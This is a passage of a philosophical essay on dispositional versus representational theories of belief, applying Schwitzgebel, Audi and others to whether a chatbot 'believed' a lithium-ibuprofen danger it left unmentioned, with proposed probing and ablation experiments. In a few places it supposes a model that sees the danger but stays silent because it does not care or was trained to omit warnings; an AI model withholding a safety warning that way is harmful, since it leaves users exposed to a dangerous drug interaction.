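Paterson also thinks philosophers credit people with so many beliefs because they misapply the contrast between occurrent and dispositional belief. Audi uses the contrast modestly. He believes that he is a conscientious citizen, and he still believes it in dreamless sleep. Other writers use "occurrent" more narrowly, for beliefs a person is consciously attending to. The two uses differ when Katy knocks a precious glass off a cupboard and catches it without thinking. Her belief that the glass is valuable affects what she does, although she isn't attending to it. Paterson accepts that beliefs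 can be latent in these ways, but he rejects treating everything a person would say if asked as a latent belief.

Paterson thinks that belief is a disposition, so he has to explain why Mary's disposition to say "yes" if someone asks whether she is under eighteen feet isn't already the belief. He compares her to glasses that darken in sunlight. Indoors, the lenses are disposed to change, but they don't yet have the disposition to reflect light that they will have after the change. Similarly, Mary is disposed to form the belief but doesn't have it yet.

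The comparison works better for 112 than for Mary. We can test a lens before and after it darkens, and we can test whether someone notices the misprint before and after doing the sum. But we can hardly name anything Mary would do after the question about eighteen feet that she wouldn't have done before it. She would already have laughed at a dress pattern for someone that tall. Audi's defenders can attribute that to her belief about her actual height, but then the case for denying her the belief about eighteen feet is that the theory is simpler without it, and no observation directly supports the denial.

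### Tom's missing keys

Schiller argues that a person can also believe something without being disposed to judge it. Tom rides an exercise bike at the gym with his office keys in the cupholder. He usually pockets the keys afterwards, walks to his office and unlocks the door. Today he sets off without them. Schiller says that Tom believes the keys are in his pocket, since he is on his way to do something he knows he needs them for. But if someone asks whether he has his keys, Tom may immediately judge that he left them at the gym. In that case, he was disposed to judge the opposite of what he believed even before he was asked.

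If Tom believed all along that the keys were at the gym, as one could reply, that belief had no influence on what he did, while the proposition that they were in his pocket played every role we expect of a belief. Schiller answers another reply, that Tom was acting out of habit, by adding choices that habit doesn't explain because they aren't part of the routine. Tom decides to use the side door, which needs a key, and plans to stop by another building to have the key copied.

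Schiller also says that appealing to habit would force us to deny that Tom believes his keys are in his pocket on ordinary days, when they really are there, because the two cases are psychologically the same. But they differ, because today Tom has some memory of the cupholder that is ready to surface, and on ordinary days he doesn't. Someone could reasonably say that this memory leaves him in between believing and not believing. It is much less plausible that his answer to the question simply reports what he believed while he was walking.

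The philosopher David Lewis described "finkish" dispositions, which vanish whenever something triggers them. Perhaps Tom was disposed to judge that he had his keys, and the question destroyed that disposition. Schiller doubts this, because finkish cases normally involve a separate mechanism that removes the disposition when the trigger occurs. Here the trigger and the mechanism would be the same act of thinking about the keys. Whether or not Schiller is right, asking Tom is a poor way to find out what he believed a minute ago.

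### Questions that add to the answer

People who aren't forgetful have this trouble too. Gareth Evans observed that you answer "Do you think there will be a third world war?" the same way you answer "Will there be a third world war?", by thinking about the world. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, disputes the idea that this method reveals our beliefs to us. Considering whether p is true can generate a new belief about p, so the answer may not tell us what we believed before. Similarly, a chatbot asked "Do you think this is dangerous?" can answer by working through the pharmacology, without consulting any earlier opinion.

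Human memory doesn't provide a clean standard of retrieval to compare this with. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, reports that psychologists almost universally reject the picture of memory as a storehouse that returns what we put into it, which Frise attributes to Audi and other philosophers. Memory keeps the gist of an experience and loses much of the rest. When we recall the experience, we rebuild its content partly from whatever prompted us, so details from a leading question can enter the recollection. We also judge during recall whether the content came from experience or imagination, and how confident to be in it. Frise concludes that if believing requires a stored representation, people have no stored beliefs. In that case, we would be forming a belief whenever we seem to retrieve one.

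This conclusion is too sweeping for facts we know by heart, and Frise allows that some of those may survive unchanged. He also offers a substitute for stored belief. A person has it if they are disposed to believe p, are disposed to think they believed it before, and are not disposed to think they have changed their mind. The test works well for 112, because the answer feels new. Mary probably counts as a believer again, since she would surely say she had always thought she was under eighteen feet.

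Retrieval also fails by degrees. In an example from Moore's *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), a man needs some effort, or a list of names to choose from, to recall that an old friend is called Konstantin. When the list helps him, it supplies part of the answer, and there is no exact point at which he stops remembering the name and starts working it out.

### What a follow-up question shows about a model

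Suppose the user in the lithium case asks, after the ibuprofen schedule, "Is this dangerous for me?", and the model replies, "Yes, dangerous." A researcher could look for three things to find out whether the model already had this belief or formed it in response to the question.

- **Whether the model represented the danger before the question.** This is easier to check in a model than in a person. In a standard chatbot, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the word "ibuprofen", and throughout the schedule, are the same whether or not the question follows. The researcher can probe them without any risk that the question has contaminated them. If there is no sign of danger there, the question probably produced the belief, although a probe can miss things.

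- **Whether the danger already affected the schedule.** The model might have behaved like Katy and acted on the danger without mentioning it, for instance by setting a lower daily limit than it would for someone on a harmless medicine. If removing the danger pattern also removes that precaution, the danger was already guiding the answer. If the schedule stays the same, the result is harder to read, since a standing belief can sit idle. It is also possible that the model resembled Tom, and wrote the schedule on the assumption that ibuprofen was fine for this user.

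- **Whether the follow-up answer draws on the earlier state.** The researcher could keep the question but replace the danger pattern at the earlier tokens with activations from a matching conversation about a harmless medicine. If the reply changes to "No", it depended on what the model had already computed, which is the closest thing to retrieval. If the model still replies "Yes", it probably worked out the danger afresh from the names of the drugs, or it had a second copy of the result somewhere else. The researcher would also have to check that the model can still list the user's medicines. Otherwise the replacement may have deleted the facts about the drugs along with the conclusion.

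These results may not match. The danger pattern might be present from the start and have no effect on the schedule, but then be used to produce the follow-up answer. Audi could call that a standing belief that the model failed to use when writing the schedule. Or the pattern might be present, but the model might compute the follow-up answer afresh from the drug names without using it. The reply "Yes, dangerous" would then be no evidence of an earlier belief, even though the information was there all along.

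Consistent behaviour can't replace these tests. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses separate, one-off decisions to test whether a single underlying belief state could account for a model's different outputs. But a model that worked out the same judgment from scratch every time could be just as consistent as one that stored the judgment and looked it up. A model's later remark, "I should have mentioned that earlier," is also little evidence that it had represented the danger before, because it could write that sentence as a fitting apology either way.

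### A model that rereads the conversation

Audi's contrast assumes that keeping a result differs from producing it again. The difference is less clear in language models, because in the simplest set-up they process the whole conversation again for every new token. To begin its reply to the follow-up question, the model would process the message about lithium again, then the message about the ankle, and the danger pattern would appear at "ibuprofen" with the same values as before. The model would form this same state again for each token of the reply, always before it processed the question.

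In practice, the software usually saves some of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens and reuses them, because this is much faster. Apart from tiny rounding differences, a fresh run would produce the same numbers and the same probabilities for the next word. If an engineer deleted the saved numbers between two messages, the user would notice only a short delay. The model seems to be retrieving a stored state when it reuses these numbers, but it would be very odd if deleting them changed whether it had a standing belief about the user.

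It is better to draw the line inside the computation, between a follow-up answer that uses a conclusion the model had reached by the end of the ankle message and one that combines the two drug names only after the question. This distinction applies whether the software saves the numbers or recomputes them, and the replacement experiment tests for it. But both routes use the same attention mechanism, often in the same pass through the layers, and one answer can use both. The model might also have got halfway before the question, say to "this drug affects the kidneys", and done the rest afterwards. The reply would then be partly retrieved and partly formed, rather like Konstantin's name when it comes back with the help of a list.

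It is also unclear whether the earlier conversation should count as the model's memory or as evidence in front of it. Frise discusses Alvin Goldman's example of a train passenger who has just woken up and hasn't opened his eyes. He would form beliefs about the landscape if he looked, but he doesn't have them yet. Dispositionalists can exclude such cases by not counting dispositions that depend on new sensory information. The model differs from the passenger because it has already processed everything the user wrote, and the follow-up adds nothing about lithium or ibuprofen. But it isn't quite like someone remembering a conversation either, since every word is still available to it. It is more like a pharmacist who has read a patient's notes and still has them open on the desk. If the pharmacist is asked about the risk, glances at the page and answers correctly, we can't tell from the answer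 alone whether they had already noticed the problem.

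## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

For a dispositionalist, the pharmacist's belief consists in what the pharmacist would do, say, conclude and feel across many situations, such as filling the patient's next prescription or hearing that the patient's hands have started to shake, so one answer doesn't settle what the pharmacist believed. In Gilbert Ryle's classic example from 1949, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells people so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. Ryle thought of belief as a "multi-track" disposition, which shows itself in many ways, unlike salt's solubility, which shows itself only when the salt dissolves.

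The model in the lithium case resembles a skater who watches someone head for thin ice and says nothing. A dispositional theory has to explain why such silence is sometimes good evidence that the skater doesn't know about the ice and sometimes no evidence at all.

### Beer in the fridge

The best-known modern version of the theory comes from Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, who compares believing something to having a personality trait. A hot-tempered person tends to respond angrily to minor provocations, to cool off slowly after a fight and to feel frustrated quickly. Being hot-tempered is nothing over and above fitting that description well enough. Similarly, believing that there is beer in the fridge is fitting the profile of someone who believes it. The profile contains three kinds of disposition:

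- *Behavioural*: saying that there is beer in the fridge when someone asks, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, offering one to a thirsty guest.
- *Cognitive*: drawing conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house, and forming new desires or habits that fit the belief.
- *Phenomenal*, meaning felt: being surprised to open the fridge and find no beer, or saying silently to oneself that there is some.

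No one could list every disposition involved in a belief, but we don't need a complete list. Probably no one has ever considered the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, yet we can easily say how a person who believed it would react to seeing Ed bowl. We usually draw a belief's dispositional profile from this everyday understanding of people, but *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, allows that scientists could construct one instead.

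No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even inward agreement with a sentence isn't enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand or deceive themselves about what they think. A person who has all the dispositions believes that there is beer in the fridge, a person who has none of them doesn't, and for anyone in between, it is more accurate to say that they believe it the more of the dispositions they have, especially the central ones. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) extends this account to desires, fears, trust and other attitudes.

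### Between believing and not believing

Ellen studied Spanish for four years and will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when she is talking about a male anarchist. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and not believing the generalisation. Saying that she believes it would help us predict which side she would take in a debate, but to predict her mistakes in conversation we had better say that she doesn't.

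Ellen feels sure of the rule in some situations but would feel equally sure that it was false if an exception came to mind. This is different from being 60 percent confident in the rule. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all this, there is nothing more to discover about what she "really" believes.

A person can also sincerely judge that something is true without fully believing it. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when they make a good point than when other students do. In another example, Ben reads that the bridge on his route to work has closed but drives toward it the next day anyway. He also persuades his spouse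 to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop.

Other philosophers attribute more definite beliefs to people like Juliet. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler base the attribution on considered judgments, and Gendler calls the contrary reactions "aliefs". David Hunter bases it on everyday conduct. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that such people switch between two beliefs, and Brie Gertler seems to credit them with both at once. Schwitzgebel replies that looking only at Juliet's judgments misses what her students most need to know about her, while her conduct alone doesn't show what she would say in an argument. The switching view doesn't settle what she believes while she is mowing the lawn. And "she believes both" makes sense only if we specify in which respects she believes each, which amounts to the in-between description.

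In a draft of the same paper, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues for ruling out occurrent belief. Corina stops running when she finishes her workout, but when Armando stops thinking about whether New York City will exist in 200 years, he still believes that it may not. The momentary event is a judgment, and it need not come from a belief, just as an object need not be fragile to break. On this view, if the model in the lithium case briefly represented the danger as real, that would be at most a judgment. Whether the model believed the danger was real would depend on what else it was disposed to do.

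### When a failure is excused

Dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Suppose Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer his guests any or even admit to having it. Schwitzgebel says that this doesn't count against Joe's belief at all. Nor would his silence if a gunman had ordered him not to speak, if his voice would set off a bomb, or if he had blacked out. These are *excusing conditions*. But if a guest asked for a beer and Joe said he had none, and he wasn't lying, had understood the question and was under no outside pressure, we would naturally conclude that he didn't realise the beer was there.

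These cases differ in how widely Joe fails to act as a believer would. In the gunman case, he fails to mention the beer only in a narrow range of circumstances. When the gunman leaves, he will go to the fridge for a beer, and he may have been thinking about it the whole time. The unexplained denial suggests that Joe lacks much more of the profile, and that he will also go out to buy beer and be surprised to find some at home.

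Schwitzgebel considers making this a general principle but doubts that it would add anything. Calling a failure excused already means that the overall pattern survives it, so the principle mostly restates what "other things being equal" means. But it does separate two judgments we have to make: how widely the pattern is likely to fail, given that it has failed here, and how much a failure in these circumstances matters. He thinks practised judgment handles both better than explicit rules would, as it does with exceptions to generalisations in science.

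Some conditions only partly excuse a failure. Schwitzgebel mentions distraction, apparent failure to reason correctly and ignorance of related topics. If Joe knows that his fridge is packed with Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a beer, it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

Excuses also need limits, since we could otherwise defend any claim about anyone's beliefs by excusing every failure. In the later paper on professed beliefs, Schwitzgebel suggests rejecting an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the street still believes that it will hold him, because the trembling is a narrow exception and arguably an excused one. Kaipeng sincerely judges that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield, regrets the deaths of good people and takes steps to postpone his own, and no single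 excuse covers all of these failures.

### Three silences in the lithium case

In the lithium case, the belief in question is that regular ibuprofen is dangerous for this user. For an assistant that is trying to keep the user well, the profile would include dispositions to:

- warn the user when they ask for an ibuprofen schedule;
- say "no", or "not without checking with your doctor", when they ask whether the combination is safe;
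- object if they say that ibuprofen goes with everything they take;
- leave regular ibuprofen out of a weekly medication plan, or add a blood test;
- suggest paracetamol before another NSAID if they want an alternative;
- consider lithium poisoning if they later report a tremor;
- drop the concern on learning that they no longer take lithium;
- feel something like worry, if the assistant can feel anything.

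The original reply shows only that the model didn't warn the user on one occasion. The implications depend on why it gave no warning and how it would have handled the other situations.

Suppose the company that runs the chatbot has told it to discuss only dosing schedules. This instruction works much like the gunman. If it explains the silence, the model should give a warning when a researcher deletes the instruction and reruns the same conversation. However, changing the prompt might also change the model's dispositions rather than just reveal them. If the model still gives no warning, the instruction does not excuse the silence.

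The instruction also excuses the model only for leaving out warnings. The model is still free to write a weekly medication plan, and a believer would have good reason to leave regular ibuprofen out of it. If the model schedules ibuprofen three times a day for a month, the instruction not to give warnings doesn't explain that.

Suppose instead that there was no such instruction, but that training rewarded short answers and discouraged cautions that users hadn't asked for. The cause of the silence is then inside the model, but an internal cause can still count as an excuse, as Joe's stinginess does. If the model answers direct questions correctly, plans around the interaction and recommends paracetamol, most of its dispositional profile is intact. It fails only to volunteer the warning, and so resembles a pharmacist who knows the risks but doesn't mention them unless asked.

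But "it was trained that way" isn't a sufficient excuse by itself. Training shapes nearly everything a language model does, so this excuse could defend any claim about what any model believes, which Schwitzgebel's limit is meant to prevent. If the habit also affects the medication plan and the choice of painkiller, the model lacks most of the dispositions in the profile, and calling the cause a habit doesn't justify attributing the belief to it.

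It also matters how serious the failure is. A user who has never heard of the interaction won't ask about it, so an unprompted warning is the part of the profile they most need. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model to catch drug interactions could reasonably refuse to say that the model believes there is a danger, while a researcher predicting the model's medication plans could say that it does. Schwitzgebel accepts this kind of variation. The model's dispositions are the same in both cases, but the best short description of them depends on what the speaker needs to know.

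In the third version, the model has the general fact about NSAIDs in its weights and the user's lithium in the conversation, but it doesn't connect them. This is a failure to reason, which Schwitzgebel treats as at most a partial excuse. It is also likely to affect the model's other answers. The medication plan will probably include ibuprofen, the suggested alternative may be another NSAID, and the model may attribute a tremor to too much coffee. Similarly, Ben has the information available when he sends his spouse to the dry cleaner, but it doesn't affect his plans.

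A direct question about safety could still get the right answer, because it prompts the model to combine the two facts. Schwitzgebel describes a familiar human pattern of this kind, in which someone answers "P? Yes or no?" correctly but can't come up with P in reply to an open question or act on it without a cue. Audi would say this model has a disposition to believe. On Schwitzgebel's account, it has one disposition in the profile and lacks most of the others, so it is close to not believing. The medication plan is therefore a better test than the direct question, because a habitually silent model and a model that has never connected the drugs could answer the direct question equally well.

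### Belief without feeling

Perhaps no current model can have the last item in the profile, dispositions to have conscious experiences. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish *narrow dispositionalism*, which counts only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, from *wide dispositionalism*, which also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Marcus held narrow versions. For Stalnaker, someone believes P if they tend to do what would get them what they want in a world where P and their other beliefs are true. A model could meet that condition without having conscious experiences.

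Schwitzgebel's dispositional profile for a belief includes conscious experiences as well as behavior. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he therefore holds that an entity with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer. A model without conscious experience would lack an important part of the profile even if it warned every lithium user and planned every dose around the interaction.

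Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. They argue that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly tell that the aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. They also say that, to their knowledge, Schwitzgebel has given no argument that wide dispositionalism explains more than a narrow version that includes cognitive dispositions.

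Schwitzgebel's paper on robots gives a practical reason to consider more than behaviour. We want to know what people think and feel as well as what they will do, and we would hesitate to say that someone believes P if they always said P while inwardly thinking the opposite. This is a good reason to care about a friend's inner life, but it matters less to a user who only needs to know whether a chatbot will catch a dangerous combination. Schwitzgebel has no strong objection to using a purely behavioural account for practical purposes.

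For systems whose consciousness is in doubt, he proposes the term *belief\** (with an asterisk), which sets experience aside. Roughly, a language model has the belief\* that P if it:

- consistently says P when someone asks;
- often says P when P bears on something else it is writing;
- rarely denies P, or P's obvious consequences, or claims not to know;
- commonly states an important consequence of P, or enters a state that makes it likelier to do so later;
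- keeps these dispositions unless it gets new evidence against P.

The silent reply alone violates none of these conditions. The second requires only that the model "often" mention the danger when it is relevant, so a single omission is weak evidence against the belief\*, but silence in most conversations of this kind would be strong evidence. The fourth gives internal states a role, since a danger pattern that produced no warning now but made a later one more likely would help satisfy it.

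In March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that models generally failed to meet these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, said that iron was element 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally chose cobalt. Newer models have long since replaced that one, and even then he thought that models were stable about common knowledge, such as the capital of France. He expects that people will eventually drop the asterisk when they talk about what machines believe. Suppose someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is away, and the robot returns to the old drawer and asks who took them. People would naturally say that it thought the pills were still there.

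### Dennett's observer

Interpretationism, the rival theory that Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, also ties belief to patterns of behaviour. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *AI Wellbeing* explains that Dennett doesn't think thermometers have beliefs about temperature, because he requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device would, and with a thermometer it doesn't.

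A dispositionalist compares the model with the profile for one belief at a time, while an interpretationist looks for the set of beliefs and goals that best explains everything it does. In the lithium case, an observer might explain the schedule by saying that the model thinks ibuprofen is safe, that it sees the danger but is following orders, or that it sees the danger and has no interest in preventing it. These explanations predict different answers to later questions. A probe result could suggest which one to test first, but an interpretationist would accept one only after seeing how the model behaved.

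### What the profile doesn't explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions can't explain how beliefs cause anything. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass, since something also has to hit it. A dispositionalist could say that the cause is whatever state underlies the disposition, but that state would have to be neural or psychological. They think that no kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief, and that if the state is a mental representation, dispositionalism becomes representationalism.

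In his 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel accepts calling the underlying state the belief, provided that the laws of nature guarantee that the state and the profile always occur together. He later points out that people say "the glass broke because it was fragile" without any view about mechanisms. That defends the ordinary use of beliefs as explanations, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. If removing the danger pattern also removed a model's warnings, researchers would learn something that no list of dispositions contains. A dispositionalist can welcome the result as an explanation of why the model fits the profile and still deny that the belief consists in the pattern.

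A card-sorting experiment supports the same point. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both end up with the same pile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the extra negations in the second group's representation of the task. A dispositionalist can add "sorts slowly" to the profile of someone with the second belief, but that restates the result without explaining it. Similarly, a dispositionalist can accurately say that the small model half believed a fact when it could name a capital at the end of a sentence but not after a list entry. But the experimenters learned more by asking what the model had stored and what it could access.

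Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's third argument uses a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did a tedious knob-turning task, and the experimenters then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 for this lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. The usual explanation is that $20 justified the lie and $1 didn't, so the $1 group reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see such findings as laws about how beliefs change, which nobody would discover by thinking about what a typical believer does.

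The dispositionalist can again extend the profile, this time with a tendency to feel uncomfortable at contrary evidence, but would have had no reason to predict that discomfort. Schwitzgebel's better reply is that these findings are about humans, and an account of belief in general shouldn't depend on details of human psychology that an alien or an AI system might lack. Schwitzgebel elsewhere calls dispositionalism "flexibly minimalist" about how minds are built. This minimalism helps more in deciding whether a very different system has beliefs at all than in explaining why a particular system said nothing about lithium.

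Moore and Botterill argue that most beliefs don't have a profile. Someone who thinks a cup contains hemlock will normally leave it alone, but Socrates knew what was in the cup and drank it. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed to catch a train or pull the duvet back up. And there seems to be hardly anything people typically do because they believe Napoleon died on St Helena. On this view, the beer example works only because most people share certain tastes and customs. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are information, and that what someone does with information depends on their other mental states and their situation.

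Schwitzgebel can accept much of this, since he never tried to define belief without mentioning desires or other beliefs. The profile includes going to the fridge *if the believer wants a beer*. The belief about Napoleon also involves more dispositions than Moore and Botterill allow. They consider whether the believer would assert it, but the believer would also conclude that Napoleon died on an island, notice the mistake in a book that said Paris, and be surprised to see his deathbed in a French museum labelled as the place where he died.

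Their objection still has some force, because we derived these dispositions from the content of the belief. We built the lithium profile the same way, but also assumed that the assistant wants to keep the user well. Without that assumption, its silence is much weaker evidence about what it believes. Schwitzgebel excuses a skater who fails to warn others because he would enjoy watching them fall in, and the same reasoning would excuse a model that saw the danger and didn't care. That model could believe in the danger as fully as one that warns every user, so researchers need some evidence about a model's goals before they can infer its beliefs from its silence.

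Both sets of critics also offer their own explanations of in-between cases. Geraldine, for example, sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana but is suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she believes both that he smokes and that he doesn't, and stores the two beliefs separately. Moore and Botterill agree that some cases involve conflicting beliefs, but think that others involve poor access to a memory, or a conflict between a conscious belief and unconscious information. Ben may simply be following a habit that his new belief failed to interrupt.

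These distinctions are useful because they suggest different experiments and remedies. But Moore and Botterill accept that there may be no definite answer about what a person really believes, even when we know which representations they have. On that point they are closer to Schwitzgebel than the dispute suggests. If a model warns some lithium users but not others, both sides could agree that "it believes there is a danger" is only partly right. They could still disagree about whether a full list of the model's dispositions would leave anything to explain.

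### A readable state that affects nothing

Suppose the probe works perfectly, but the danger pattern has no effect on anything the model does, in this conversation or any other. On a narrow dispositional view, the pattern then contributes nothing to belief. Schwitzgebel imagines a creature whose inner workings are as similar to ours as possible, but which has no tendency to act, think or feel as though plaid dungarees are hideous. He says the creature doesn't find them hideous, whatever its internal structure. The model might still believe there is a danger, but only if some other part of it produced the right dispositions.

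Representationalists would judge this pattern the same way, since they too require a belief to be available for use. The theories disagree about a model that has all the same dispositions, but not because it represents the danger. A dispositionalist would say this model has the belief, but a strict representationalist wouldn't.

A pattern that had no effect on one reply may still underlie other dispositions in the profile. If it would keep ibuprofen out of next week's plan, or help produce a warning when the user mentions a tremor, the dispositionalist has good reason to be interested in it. A researcher who removes the pattern and sees the same schedule has tested only one of the dispositions. To show that the pattern affects none of them, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with the other requests.

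Under wide dispositionalism, a creature can have beliefs it is unable to act on. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", which have thoughts and feelings about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them. Schwitzgebel counts them as believers because they have the experiences and their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour. Similarly, a danger pattern with no effect on the model's output could count towards belief if it came with something like a feeling of alarm. But a probe's ability to separate dangerous conversations from harmless ones isn't evidence of any feeling.

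A company could also give the pattern an effect by connecting the probe to software that adds a warning whenever the pattern appears. The chatbot service would then warn lithium users about ibuprofen, but the model inside it would be no more disposed to do so than before. Even the service would have only one disposition from the profile, and it might still print the warning above a medication plan that includes ibuprofen three times a day.

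## Surveys on when people say that someone knows or believes

Philosophers often defend a theory of belief by appealing to what we would say, as Schwitzgebel did about Joe's beer and Lycan about Mary's height. Some philosophers now check such appeals by giving short stories to non-philosophers and asking what the characters know or believe. These surveys can test which notion of belief ordinary speakers use, but they can't show what belief is, because most speakers might use the word loosely or in more than one way.

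Most of the surveys compare "believes" with "knows". The traditional view, called the *entailment thesis*, is that nobody can know something without believing it. In the lithium case, a researcher who finds the danger pattern may well say that the model "knew". If the traditional view is right, the researcher is then committed to saying that the model believed it too.

### Radford's examinee

In 1966 Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth died, he gets many right, although he thinks he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but didn't believe it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory. Radford suspected that philosophers resisted his conclusion because they had learned the traditional definition of knowledge from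 too few examples. If so, people who had never learned it should be more willing to agree with him.

In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) tested this on passers-by at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each person read one story and answered one question about it, and 30 people answered each version of the question.

In their version of Radford's story, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. As she reaches the question about that date, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, can't recall the date and writes "1603", thinking that she is guessing. In one group, 87% said that Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, while only 37% of the other group said that she believed it.

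The other four stories gave smaller or similar gaps:

- Jamie has just watched a horror film in which aliens hatch in taps, and she shouts at a friend not to turn one on. 83% said she knew that only water would come out, and 30% that she believed it.
- Juliet, in this version, is prejudiced against student athletes. She has good evidence that they are as capable as her other students, and says so, but treats them as less intelligent. 63% said she knew that they were as capable, and 23% that she believed it.
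- Ben drives toward the bridge that he has read is closed. 67% said he knew that it was closed, and 50% that he believed it.
- Tim explains away two years of evidence that his wife is having an affair, including her confession. 87% said he knew about it, and 67% that he believed it.

The gaps for Ben and Tim were too small to be statistically significant on their own. When the researchers asked another 40 people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, 21 said yes.

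Two control stories count against the idea that people hesitated to say Kate believed the answer because they could say she knew it, just as we avoid "some" when "all" is true. In one, a man watches a tree fall, and most people said both that he knew it had fallen and that he believed it. In the other, Kate wrote the wrong year, 1613, so she couldn't have known it, but still only 27% said that she believed it.

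Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the gap with Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet is able to act on her evidence about athletes but doesn't tend to. Knowledge would then require only that the information is somewhere in the mind and available to guide action, while belief would require using it fairly consistently. This fits Schwitzgebel's theory, since he can treat all five characters as in-between believers who nevertheless know.

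### The dog and the geocentrist

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies. One story was about Cassie, a border collie who barks four times when someone asks her "what is 2 + 2". Another was about Karen, whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. Karen still accepts this, but on her physics exam she answers "true" to the statement that the earth revolves around the sun.

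In *Belief through Thick and Thin*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015) asked the same people both whether someone knows something and whether she believes it. They found that 28% said Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but doesn't believe it, and 46% said Karen knows that the earth moves but doesn't believe it.

Murray and colleagues argue that the capacity-tendency account doesn't explain these answers. Cassie, for example, barks the right number whenever anyone asks, and so seems to have the tendency as well as the capacity. They propose that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent. Karen can give the examiner's answer without assenting to it, and people may doubt that a dog can assent to arithmetic.

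Their stories also included a cash register. Buckwalter and colleagues left it out of their follow-up experiments, which used the three cases they considered most promising: Karen, Cassie and God. A cash register would be a poor stand-in for a chatbot, since it can't discuss the sums it does.

### Kate's panic and the sleeping student

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that people denied Kate's belief because they took "believe" to mean an occurrent belief. The details that make her seem not to believe the date, such as her blank mind and her feeling of guessing, concern what she is experiencing at the time. But the date is still in her memory and presumably guided what she wrote. On this view, Kate still has the dispositional belief, and her panic keeps it from coming to mind, much as thick packaging keeps a fragile glass from shattering when something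 hits it.

They first asked the same people both questions about the original story, and 18 out of 35 said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it. They then tried to draw attention to standing belief in three ways.

In one version, they asked whether Kate still believed the date in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it. Only 9 out of 46 people said that she knew without believing, and 61% said that she did both. In another version, Kate's study partner Dave has slept through his alarm and is missing the exam. The researchers asked about Dave first, and 83% said that he believed the date while asleep. When they asked about Kate, only 10 out of 53 said that she knew without believing. Finally, they asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, and 55% said that she both knew it and was disposed to believe it.

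The version with Dave is the best evidence of the three, because it keeps the plain word "believe". It may still have pushed people toward consistency, since it is awkward to say that a sleeping student believes something but that the student who studied with him and is awake doesn't. In the first version, Rose and Schaffer practically told people what to count as belief. Joshua Knobe raised this worry with them, and they accepted it as legitimate and used the story about Dave to address it. Their definition is also weaker than the representationalist's, because it counts information that Kate can't access.

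"Disposed to believe" is worse, because someone who accepts Audi's distinction could consistently say that Kate is disposed to believe the date but does not believe it.

Rose and Schaffer treat Juliet separately because they suspect that people say she "knows" partly to condemn her. To test this, they wrote a story about an absent-minded Juliet who thinks it is Saturday but goes through her Wednesday routine. Of 42 people, 26 said that the prejudiced Juliet knew without believing, but only 12 of 43 said so of the absent-minded one. Blame may explain the difference, but the stories also differ in another way. The prejudiced Juliet says something true but acts as if it were false, whereas the absent-minded Juliet acts correctly despite being wrong about the day in her thoughts.

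### Thick and thin belief

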